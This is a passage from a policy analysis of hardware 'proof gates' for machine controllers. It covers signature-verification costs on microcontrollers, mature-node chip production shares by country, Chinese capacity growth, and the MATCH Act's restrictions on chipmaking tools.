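No threshold exempts the weakest chips, so every controller in a covered machine needs its own gate or another chip that checks for it. A digital signature takes the least computing for a gate to check. It is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify.

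*Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) timed signature verification on a 64 MHz 32-bit microcontroller. Verifying a signature with Ed25519, a widely used scheme, took about 40 milliseconds with one software library and 1,953 with another. The faster library needed 14 KB of program memory and the slower one 5 KB. Both used under 2 KB of working memory.

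A powerful enough quantum computer would break Ed25519, which matters for machines that stay in service for 20 years. The standard replacement, ML-DSA, has much larger signatures. Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, measured it on the RP2040, a 125 MHz microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Verification took 44 to 120 milliseconds, depending on the security level. They estimate that chips of the same family with a slower multiplier would take about one and a half times as long. They used plain reference code, so carefully optimized code could run faster. They also cite an earlier version of the scheme whose verification fits in under 3 KB of memory.

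These times are too long for a gate on such a chip to verify a signature for each correction, because a flight loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per pass and a motor loop at 15 kHz has 67 microseconds. The gate can instead verify one signed permission that sets limits for a period, such as a maximum speed for the next ten seconds, and then compare every command with those limits. Each comparison takes a few dozen cycles. One ML-DSA check every ten seconds would use about 1 percent of the RP2040's processing time.

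A chip takes longer to run a check when it is busy with other work. The Texas Instruments motor controller has 45 percent of its 80 MHz to spare, or 36 million cycles a second. If a check needed as many cycles as it does on the RP2040, it would take between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds with the motor running. That is fast enough for permission to start a pump but too slow for an emergency command, so a sensible rule would always let a machine stop without permission.

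The weakest chips have a harder time with signatures. On an 8-bit AVR chip, producing an Ed25519 signature takes 19 million cycles, according to a comparison in *qDSA* (2017). That is 1.2 seconds at 16 MHz, and verifying takes longer. Memory is a bigger obstacle. *Zirah* (2026) reports that at the middle security level of ML-DSA, a signature is 3,309 bytes and a public key is 1,952. The chip that runs Grbl can steer a milling machine, but its 2,048 bytes of working memory cannot hold the signature that would permit the cut. A builder would have to replace the chip or add a secure element.

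All these figures are for signatures. Tegmark and Omohundro expect cheap, reliable hardware to check mathematical proofs as well, but published timings for a proof checker on a microcontroller are hard to find. As a rough estimate, if a proof has 1,000 steps and the checker compares 100 symbols per step at 20 cycles each, checking it takes 2 million cycles. That is 16 milliseconds on the RP2040, less time than a signature takes. But a proof about a real motor program could be thousands of times longer, and the checker must also store the rules and earlier results that the proof cites. Short proofs of narrow rules probably fit on a one-dollar chip, but it would be unwise to assume more until someone has built such a checker.

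Tegmark and Omohundro allow a larger computer to check the full proof once, in advance, and sign the result, so the machine's gate only has to verify the signature. This weakens the guarantee, because a thief who steals the signing key can approve anything.

Either way, certified chips would come from the same mature fabs as the uncertified ones, often as revised versions of the same products. A government that cut those fabs off from tools or materials would stop production of both, so it needs a control point where it can tell the designs apart.

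## Mapping who makes older-generation chips

Published figures for China's share of older-generation chip production range from under 9 percent to over 40 percent. Most are probably right, because they measure different things. An assessor needs to know what each figure counts before asking how much production a chip rule would miss.

### Capacity, output and sales

A fab's capacity is the largest number of wafers it could process in a month, its output is the number it does process, and its utilisation rate is output divided by capacity. Analysts usually convert capacity and output to one wafer size, because a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC, China's largest foundry, shipped the equivalent of about 9.7 million 8-inch wafers in 2025 and ran at 93.5 percent of capacity. Its capacity was therefore about 865,000 wafers a month, of which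 about 56,000 went unused.

Revenue is a poor guide to who could make a microcontroller, because a wafer of the newest chips sells for many times the price of a wafer of older chips. TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The main Chinese foundries, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip, together took 8.5 percent. Their share was down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, even though Chinese foundries had added a great deal of capacity for older chips, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

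Foundry figures also leave out integrated device manufacturers, which make their own designs in their own fabs. Large ones such as Texas Instruments, Infineon and STMicroelectronics make many of the power and analog chips on the path to a motor. Some also buy newer microcontrollers from foundries. A map limited to foundries would leave out much of the production behind the roughly 700 power and analog parts in Boulay's car.

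A fab and its owner can be in different countries. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has fabs in the Chinese cities of Xiamen and Suzhou, and TechInsights' *Semi capacity in China to grow 40% in next 5 years* counts Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs together. Chinese law governs what the Xiamen fab may make, but Taiwan has some influence over it through UMC. A useful map therefore lists each fab's location, owner, processes, capacity and utilisation rate.

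Definitions of "mature" chips vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts the usual threshold at 22 or 28 nm, but some US Commerce Department rules also use wafer diameter and packaging, and Chinese policy treats 28 nm as advanced.

### Shares by country

The fullest regional breakdown comes from SEMI and covers chips of every node. Sarah Stewart, who heads the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, cited it in her *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025). SEMI projected that at the end of 2025 China would have 30 percent of the world's fab capacity, Taiwan 17, South Korea 16, Japan 14, the Americas 9, Europe and the Middle East 8, and Southeast Asia 5. Much of South Korea's capacity makes memory and some of Taiwan's is leading-edge, so China's share of mature capacity is higher than 30 percent. The Congressional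 Research Service cites a TrendForce estimate that China produced 34 percent of the world's mature chips in 2024.

SEMI's China president, Lily Feng, put China's share of the 22 to 40 nm range at 37 percent in 2026 and projected 42 percent for 2028, according to Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026). Reuters compares China's capacity with global output, so the percentages may mix the two measures. The 22 to 40 nm range includes the newest microcontrollers but few gate drivers or power transistors. Many of those are made on 8-inch lines, where SEMI expects Chinese firms to have 1.7 million of the world's 7.7 million wafers a month in 2026, or 22 percent, according to 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report.

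China also seems weaker in analog chips. TrendForce's *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry* (2026) reports a significant shortage of Chinese capacity for high-end analog chips. The manufacturer Silan plans to reduce the shortage with a 12-inch line in Xiamen. So a rule without China would cover a smaller share of microcontrollers than of gate drivers.

The Chinese share is likely to rise. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) attributes nearly 70 percent of the expansion in 12-inch mature capacity to Chinese foundries. TSMC and Samsung have been cutting 8-inch capacity since the second half of 2025, which is one reason the world total is shrinking. SMIC has four large 12-inch fabs under construction or recently finished, with a combined target of about 340,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above. That is equivalent to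 765,000 8-inch wafers a month, not far short of SMIC's total capacity in 2025, though the 2025 figure may already include some of the new capacity. Nexchip plans another 55,000 12-inch wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm.

In 2023 TrendForce expected China to have 33 percent of mature foundry capacity by 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). It raised the figure to 39 percent later that year, according to I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. The Congressional Research Service puts the share at over 38 percent by 2030, and Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 40 percent by the early 2030s. The Office of the US Trade Representative made the highest forecast, projecting in 2024 that China would have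 about half of capacity for mature logic chips by 2029, but this assumes that companies build the fabs they have announced. Around 40 percent of all mature capacity by 2030 seems a reasonable planning figure.

### How concentrated the foundries are

The table shows the ten largest foundries by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's ranking combines revenue from all nodes, so the last column is a rough estimate. It assumes that TSMC and Samsung earn 15 percent of their foundry revenue from mature nodes and that the others earn all of theirs from mature nodes. This slightly overstates the mature-node revenue of SMIC and GlobalFoundries, which also make some newer chips.

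| Foundry | Headquarters | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of all foundry revenue | Estimated share of mature revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 40.2 | 72.5% | 33% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 3.26 | 5.9% | 3% |
| SMIC | China | 3.01 | 5.4% | 16% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 2.18 | 3.9% | 12% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1.79 | 3.2% | 10% |
| Hua Hong | China | 1.27 | 2.3% | 7% |
| Tower | Israel | 0.46 | 0.8% | 2% |
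| VIS | Taiwan | 0.45 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Nexchip | China | 0.45 | 0.8% | 2% |
| PSMC | Taiwan | 0.43 | 0.8% | 2% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 5,350 for all foundry revenue, or about 5,300 using the slightly older shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. For the most advanced logic chips, the index is between 8,100 and 8,200, because TSMC's share of around 90 percent contributes 8,100 and its rivals can add at most 100.

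For mature nodes, the estimated shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,650. The index falls to about 1,350 if TSMC and Samsung earn only 10 percent of their revenue from those nodes, and rises to about 2,000 if they earn 20 percent. That range includes 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Leading-edge production is as concentrated as a market with 1.2 equal-sized suppliers, while mature production is as concentrated as one with five to seven. The true equivalent number of suppliers for mature chips is higher, because the calculation omits firms that manufacture their own designs.

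An average can hide a near-monopoly in a single product, though. Tom's Hardware puts UMC's share of 28 nm driver chips for small display panels above 90 percent, which alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index over 8,100 for that product. Display drivers don't control movement, so an assessor should repeat the calculation for each type of chip on the path to an actuator, counting only fabs that have the right process.

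Governments matter more than firms here because a rule binds every firm under the government that makes it. By these estimates, foundries headquartered in Taiwan earn about half of the revenue from mature chips, and Chinese foundries earn about a quarter. China's share of capacity is higher than its share of revenue, partly because its foundries charge less.

### Is China building too much?

The reasons China is adding so much capacity are disputed, and they affect where uncertified chips would turn up. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) accuses Beijing of flooding world markets with subsidised excess supply across high-tech manufacturing. Stewart makes the case for chips in particular, arguing that state support lets Chinese chipmakers expand without regard to demand, which lowers prices and drives out competitors, much as happened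 earlier in steel and aluminium. In a submission, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents American chip companies, adds solar panels, batteries and display panels to those precedents.

*China's IC Market Flooding*, by Dan Hutcheson, supports this view. He estimated that China had enough capacity to meet almost all the world's demand for mature chips, and that fabs worldwide were running at well below 80 percent of capacity. Average chip prices in China fell more than 10 percent in 2024, while prices elsewhere rose more than 50 percent. The price comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI processors and memory probably account for much of the rise elsewhere.

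By contrast, Arrian Ebrahimi (2024) argues in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a briefing for the French institute IFRI, that China is separating from the world market rather than flooding it. His main evidence is that SMIC's sales to customers in China rose from 47 percent of its revenue in 2017 to 80 percent in 2023. He expects Chinese demand, especially for connected devices, to absorb most of the new supply. Western chipmakers would then be harmed indirectly, because they would lose Chinese customers and have to sell more at home, which would lower prices there.

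Ebrahimi also argues that Chinese chipmakers were investing in research before capacity. He counts only $1.7 billion of capital spending by 17 Chinese firms in 2023. This argument has held up badly, since SMIC alone spent over $7 billion in 2025, about three quarters of its revenue.

Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), analysts at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, take a position between the two in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*. They accept that Chinese fabs are about as busy as the industry norm, so there is no overcapacity in the usual sense. But they point out that Chinese makers of electric cars and solar panels won their home market first and exported later, and they regard dependence on Chinese chips as a security problem whatever its cause.

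The Chinese government refused to hold consultations in the US trade investigation of its mature-chip policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times gives a view close to Beijing's. *Expansion of China's Chip Supply Offers Value to World* (2026) argues that the growth is profitable, no longer depends mainly on state support, and meets a worldwide shortage caused by the AI boom. The newspaper reports chip exports of $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, up 99.5 percent from a year earlier, and presents this as a shift from replacing imports to supplying the world. That total includes memory and other chips as well as mature ones, so it doesn't show how many microcontrollers China exports.

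Evidence since 2025 mostly goes against the claim of present overcapacity. SMIC raised prices later in 2025, after its steep cut in 28 nm wafer prices early that year had looked like the start of a flood of cheap chips. Counterpoint Research puts SMIC's utilisation at 93.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese foundries as a group ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money at mature nodes in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*. Their smaller rivals have survived too, and gross margins at second-tier foundries have recovered to 30 percent, according to Chen and Chen (2026) in *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%*.

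There is some evidence on the other side. Wang (2026), in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*, reports that CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, is seeking new capital despite persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning it sells its chips for less than they cost to make. A company without patient backers could not do that for long.

Ebrahimi's claim about domestic sales has also held up. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). But this figure covers only SMIC's direct customers and does not show where the chips end up. Chinese chip designers can sell their chips abroad, and Chinese drone makers can export them inside drones.

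The present shortage may not last, either. Taiwanese foundries have moved capacity to power chips for AI servers, so some of their older customers have turned to Chinese fabs. TSMC and GlobalFoundries are also converting mature lines to make parts for AI chip packaging (Liang, 2026, *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. If demand falls after that, the new fabs will still be there, and the Commission's warning could still prove right.

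The difference between the two accounts that matters most for a rule on proof gates is how uncertified chips would travel. If Ebrahimi is right, most would leave China inside finished machines, and a rule covering only chip imports would miss them. If the Commission is right, cheap chips would also be imported on their own.

### If Beijing does not take part

A rule without China could still cover almost two thirds of capacity at 22 to 40 nm, but builders who want uncertified controllers would need very little of the rest. At 10 square millimetres a chip, the 20 million controllers needed for 4 million small drones would fit on about 2,900 twelve-inch wafers. That is roughly 12 percent of the capacity SMIC left idle in an average month of 2025, when its factories were nearly full.

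If SMIC's new fabs used all 340,000 wafers a month for chips of that size, they would make about 28 billion a year, close to the high end of estimates for annual microcontroller sales worldwide. They won't, because they have other customers and many microcontrollers need embedded memory that not every line can make. But Chinese fabs clearly have enough capacity to supply chips for any machine a rule would cover. Without Beijing's agreement, other governments could not keep uncertified controllers from a determined builder by regulating their own fabs.

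Denial could also lead China to retaliate. Stewart warns that China could withhold mature chips to stop the final assembly of American goods, and Kilcrease and Gertz cite its 2025 controls on rare earths as a sign that it would use such leverage.

Conditional supply has better prospects, since a government can still require certified chips in machines sold at home. Fabs in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States could make them in quantity. Switching production would take some time because mature lines are busy. The chips would also have to compete with cheaper Chinese ones wherever no rule applied, but the rule would still protect machines sold at home against a stolen password.

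If China took part, an agreement among a handful of governments could cover most chip production, since SEMI's regional figures put 86 percent of all fab capacity in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Americas. Beijing funds much of China's chip industry and could probably impose controls on its fabs faster than most governments could. Its refusal to discuss American trade complaints is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety proposal.

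If Beijing does not join supply controls, other governments have to find something to restrict that Chinese fabs still buy abroad. China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado, and Hsiao finds that the country still lags in lithography and high-end measuring tools.

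## Restricting new chipmaking tools

American, Dutch and Japanese firms still supply most of the tools that Chinese fabs buy, so their governments may be able to block sales to fabs they cannot regulate directly. Blocking the sale of a tool only holds back uncertified controllers if the fab needs that tool to make them, which depends on the node. In lithography, a formula gives the finest pattern a machine can print.

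### Wavelength, aperture and node

smallest feature = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest feature is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so immersion machines fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which lets the aperture reach 1.35. The factor k<sub>1</sub> covers everything else that affects the image, such as the light-sensitive coating and the design of the mask (the plate that carries the pattern). It cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure, and 0.35 is difficult but workable in mass production. At 0.35, an immersion machine using 193 nm light can print features of about 50 nm (0.35 × 193 / 1.35).

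| Light | Aperture | Smallest feature at k<sub>1</sub> = 0.35 | Typical nodes | Chips between command and movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm | 0.65 | 197 nm | 250 nm and larger | Power transistors, older gate drivers and analog parts |
| 248 nm | 0.80 | 109 nm | 250–110 nm | Gate drivers, secure elements, older microcontrollers |
| 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 73 nm | 90–55 nm | Many current microcontrollers, newer analog parts |
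| 193 nm, immersion | 1.35 | 50 nm | 40–28 nm, smaller with repeated exposure | Newest microcontrollers, driver-assistance processors |

Despite the node's name, the finest wiring on a 28 nm chip typically repeats about every 90 nm, so the machine has to print 45 nm features. This takes a k<sub>1</sub> of about 0.31, which is still above the floor. 28 nm is roughly the smallest node a fab can make with one exposure per layer. At smaller nodes, a fab has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and produces more defects. Chinese fabs make AI chips this way, and industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

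A rule that sets its limit in nanometres also has to fix the value of k<sub>1</sub> used to calculate resolution. An immersion machine's calculated resolution is 50 nm when k<sub>1</sub> is 0.35 but 36 nm when it is 0.25, so a 45 nm limit would exempt the machine at the first value and restrict it at the second.

A fab needs its most advanced lithography machines only for a chip's finest layers. A 28 nm wafer might go through an immersion machine about ten times, and older machines print the remaining layers. Most chips on the path to a motor are made without immersion machines.

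### Deposition and etching

Deposition tools lay down thin films, and etching tools cut the printed pattern into them. No single formula ties these tools to a node, but the demands on them rise similarly as nodes shrink. A power transistor needs thick layers and trenches a few micrometres deep, which furnaces and etchers designed decades ago can produce. At 90 nm, an etcher has to cut lines whose width varies by only a few nanometres across the wafer. Many 28 nm processes add an insulating film a few nanometres thick, which a tool builds up one atomic layer at a time.

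Makers of gate drivers do not need the most specialised tools, which are used for other products. Cryogenic etchers chill the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for memory chips with many stacked layers. Other machines make the vertical connections that join stacked chips.

### What present controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls that the agency introduced in October 2022. The last substantive update came in December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in mid-2026. Advanced lithography, deposition, etching, testing and measuring equipment needs a licence. The controls also cover ordinary tools if they are going to an advanced fab. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes such a fab as one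 making logic chips below 16/14 nm, working memory (DRAM) below 18 nm, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. American toolmakers also may not service machines in those fabs. Separate restrictions apply to listed companies, including SMIC since 2020.

The Netherlands has barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended its controls to the best immersion machines in 2023. Japan has required export licences since July 2023 for 23 types of equipment, including cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching tools. Both governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including types the companies can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk.

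A Chinese fab working at 28 nm or above is outside the American end-use thresholds. It can usually buy dry lithography machines and ordinary deposition and etching tools, and often immersion machines too. China imported roughly 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. The Dutch government requires a licence for some models, so these sales either needed no licence or received one.

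Some American lawmakers want a wider ban partly because the rules are lenient towards older fabs. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports their concern that a company can buy a machine for an old fab and later use it in an advanced one.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers of Congress in April 2026. It would replace controls aimed at particular fabs with a ban on the most important tools for all of China, and it would press allies to adopt the same ban. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up.

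| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | Licence for all of China, with a policy of refusal | Licence for all of China, with a presumption of refusal |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
| Companies covered at every node | SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Chinese toolmakers |
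| Foreign-owned fabs already in China | Exempt from the country-wide ban | Exempt from the country-wide ban |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If an ally did not act in time, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to that ally's machines. It would rely on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Any amount of American content would be enough, and practically every advanced tool has some. Under the Senate bill, officials would first have to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security.

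The act probably no longer names Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry and mainly a maker of mature chips, though accounts differ and only the final text will settle it. When the House bill appeared, Rep. Baumgartner's office listed Hua Hong among five named companies in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Tom's Hardware wrote later in April that a revised draft kept all five. But the committee text dated 20 April leaves out Hua Hong, and ChinaTalk reads the act as naming only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The version now before the Senate as part of the annual defence bill, Amendment 6585, names SMIC, Huawei and the big memory makers, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the act. Even if unnamed, Hua Hong would still lose access to new immersion machines, and to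 much else if it began making advanced chips.

Hua Hong's place on the list matters more for microcontrollers and gate drivers than the immersion ban does, because a listed company loses access to tools for every node. SMIC accounts for about 16 of the 25 percentage points of mature-foundry revenue held by the three large Chinese foundries, and Hua Hong for 7, by the estimates used earlier. Listing SMIC alone would cover about two-thirds of that business, and adding Hua Hong would raise that to roughly nine-tenths.

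The general definition of a covered tool could reach older nodes too. The Senate bill covers equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make well enough and in sufficient volume to meet 75 percent of their own demand. The quality test is whether advanced chipmakers elsewhere would accept the Chinese tool, even if a maker of 90 nm microcontrollers would be satisfied with it. Officials could conclude that dry 193 nm and 248 nm machines are covered, and a ban on those would affect nearly every microcontroller line in China. But according to Amuse on X, the White House has asked congressional staff to limit the act to equipment for advanced chips.

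### Status in the defence bill

The House committee approved an amended version of the act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, then offered the act as an addition to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). On 12 November, three House committee chairs called on Congress to pass it as part of the defence bill. Zhang's (2026) *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* quotes the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, as saying on 25 November that it expected the defence bill to include the act. Congress had not yet decided in early December. The defence bill almost always passes, so inclusion would very likely make the act law.

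### The Dutch objection and the cost to allies

The Dutch government objects to the principle as well as the cost. Its foreign ministry argues that each country sets its own export policy and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany has also objected. Dutch politicians also say that Washington lets American firms sell some AI chips to China while it tries to stop European firms from selling machines there. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that his government aimed to stop the act from passing. According to Amuse on X, the Dutch trade minister has said that if it passes, his government will ask the US administration not to enforce it.

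ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would make Chinese firms develop rival machines faster. ASML has a financial interest in saying so, since China provided 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025 and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the company could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, including $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign firms could also face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to choose which government to disobey.

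The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce puts China's share of Applied Materials' systems and services revenue at 28 percent for its 2025 financial year. American toolmakers would lose some of this business, but they have already given up servicing contracts that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. Ricketts presents the act partly as a way to stop those competitors from taking American sales.

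The ban would also hurt chip buyers. Hindustan Times puts China's share of the world's 28 nm chips at about two-thirds and expects supply to tighten if Chinese fabs cannot expand. SEMI's figure is much lower, at 37 percent of capacity across the 22 to 40 nm range. Both could be right if Chinese production is concentrated at 28 nm, but the higher figure warrants caution. Either way, a shortage of 28 nm chips would affect carmakers and appliance makers in the countries that imposed the ban.

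Beijing could also retaliate. In 2025, after the United States suspended a rule on the affiliates of restricted Chinese companies, China suspended new limits on rare earths and restored exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes older chips for cars. Amuse on X cites this as proof that flexible controls can win concessions. It also shows that China already has leverage over the supply of the older chips that a ban is meant to restrict.

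### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates from the broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times. That share is an average across chipmaking steps, including some where Chinese firms compete well and one where they barely compete.

Lithography is the weak step for Chinese toolmakers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has an immersion machine, the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab uses it in production. For years SMEE has also advertised dry machines with resolutions of 90 nm and coarser. Those would suit many gate drivers and older microcontrollers, but Chinese fabs still mostly buy imported machines. A commercial fab also needs a machine that exposes enough wafers per hour and rarely breaks down, and the advertised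 resolution doesn't show whether it does either.

Chinese etching and deposition tools are much stronger. ChinaTalk judges them to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and too few to quickly replace a whole fleet of Japanese machines. Mature fabs don't need tools as capable as advanced fabs do, so a ban on foreign etchers would probably have little effect on a 90 nm line after an initial disruption. Hsiao found that measuring tools are another weakness, but older nodes also tolerate larger errors.

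The effect of restricting parts and repairs is harder to judge. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced tools in Chinese fabs to stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdraw. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and would remain. The lasers that produce the light are a more likely bottleneck because they wear out and come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacements, but there is little public evidence about how well its lasers would work in an ASML machine.

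### Where a ban would bite

The four-part test gives different results for different tools.

| Tool | Few suppliers? | Poor substitutes? | Visible holders? | Lasting hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Yes: ASML and, far behind, Nikon | Yes | Yes: a few hundred very large machines | Probably for some years |
| Dry and older lithography | Three main firms, ASML, Nikon and Canon | Partly: SMEE's machines and used tools | Less so | Weaker |
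| Deposition and etching | Several firms in three countries | No, for mature nodes | Less so | Weak |

Immersion lithography is the only chokepoint, and fabs need it only for nodes of about 40 nm and below. A ban on selling immersion machines to China would limit the growth of Chinese production of the newest microcontrollers. Most gate drivers, power transistors, analog parts and secure elements are made at nodes that don't need these machines. For those chips, only a ban on tool sales to whole companies such as SMIC would have much effect, and it would depend on many more suppliers complying.

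Even at 28 nm, a ban on new sales would not remove the machines already delivered. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Controllers for 4 million small drones would fit on 2,900 wafers. If each wafer needs ten immersion passes and a machine exposes 250 wafers an hour, one machine could complete the required 29,000 exposures in about five days, so no realistic limit on new sales would make that many controllers scarce.

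China could import more machines before a ban takes effect. At 90 a year, it would import about 37 immersion machines in the Senate's 150 days and 74 in the 300 days that the House text allows with its waiver, even without stockpiling. If SMIC's four new fabs reached their target of 340,000 wafers a month, all at 28 nm, and each machine ran three-quarters of the time, they would need about 25 immersion machines, or perhaps 50 if the machines ran more slowly. So under the House timetable, a ban could take effect after SMIC had received all the immersion machines these fabs needed.

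The restriction on servicing is the only part of the act that could reduce output from machines already in place. At SMIC, it would apply to fabs making ordinary microcontrollers as well as those making AI processors, so car and appliance makers abroad would also lose suppliers if it worked. If it failed, ASML's withdrawal could help its Chinese competitors. Hindustan Times cites a lithography veteran who expects the machines to pass to a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

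A more basic problem for proof gates is that a lithography machine prints whatever is on the mask, so a ban on it cannot spare certified chips. In principle, governments could instead supply machines, parts and servicing to a Chinese fab only if it built approved gates into its controllers. Because the machines need regular servicing, this condition would be easier to enforce than one attached to a single sale. But ASML's engineers don't see the circuit drawings, so someone would have to inspect the fab's products or designs, and Beijing would have to allow it. If Beijing were willing to cooperate that much, it might be better to ask it to regulate the fabs directly.

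The strongest case for the immersion ban concerns AI chips rather than older chips. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in *The Lithography Lever* that lithography is the part of chip production China will find hardest to copy, and that restricting it would preserve an American lead in AI computing into the 2030s. He may be right, and a shortage of AI processors in China could also limit the AI models that direct machines. But his argument depends on AI chips needing many repeated exposures on scarce lithography tools, and a microcontroller needs few or none.

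A country-wide ban on immersion machines would therefore slow the growth of Chinese 40 and 28 nm capacity at a cost to allies of several billion dollars a year, but it would have little effect on the chips that a determined builder could get. An assessor who wanted the ban for other reasons could count the slower growth as a small benefit to a rule on proof gates, but it would be hard to justify the ban for that benefit alone.

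### Signs of failure

If governments adopt the ban anyway, several public figures would show whether it is failing:

- **Imports before the deadline.** A jump in Chinese customs data for lithography machines while allies negotiate would mean that fabs are stockpiling. ASML's sales to China rose from about 15 percent of its equipment sales in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, as controls were tightening.
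- **A Chinese immersion machine in regular use.** A prototype or a government announcement means little. Repeat orders from a fab that sells 28 nm chips commercially would mean much more.
- **New capacity on schedule.** If SMIC's fabs reach their targets after the ban takes effect, the machines came from somewhere.
- **Old machines that keep running.** SMIC publishes its utilisation rate each quarter. If it stays above 90 percent a year after foreign engineers leave, the servicing ban has not worked as its supporters expected.
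- **Exceptions.** Dutch or Japanese licences for "mature" fabs, or American promises not to enforce the rule against an ally, could restore most of the trade without any change in the law.
- **Shortages at home.** If car makers in the countries behind the ban start asking for relief, the ban may be working, but it is unlikely to last.

None of these figures would show a machine that changed owners inside China or arrived secondhand from a third country. Most of the lithography machines suited to making gate drivers and older microcontrollers have already had at least one owner.

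## Restricting used chipmaking tools

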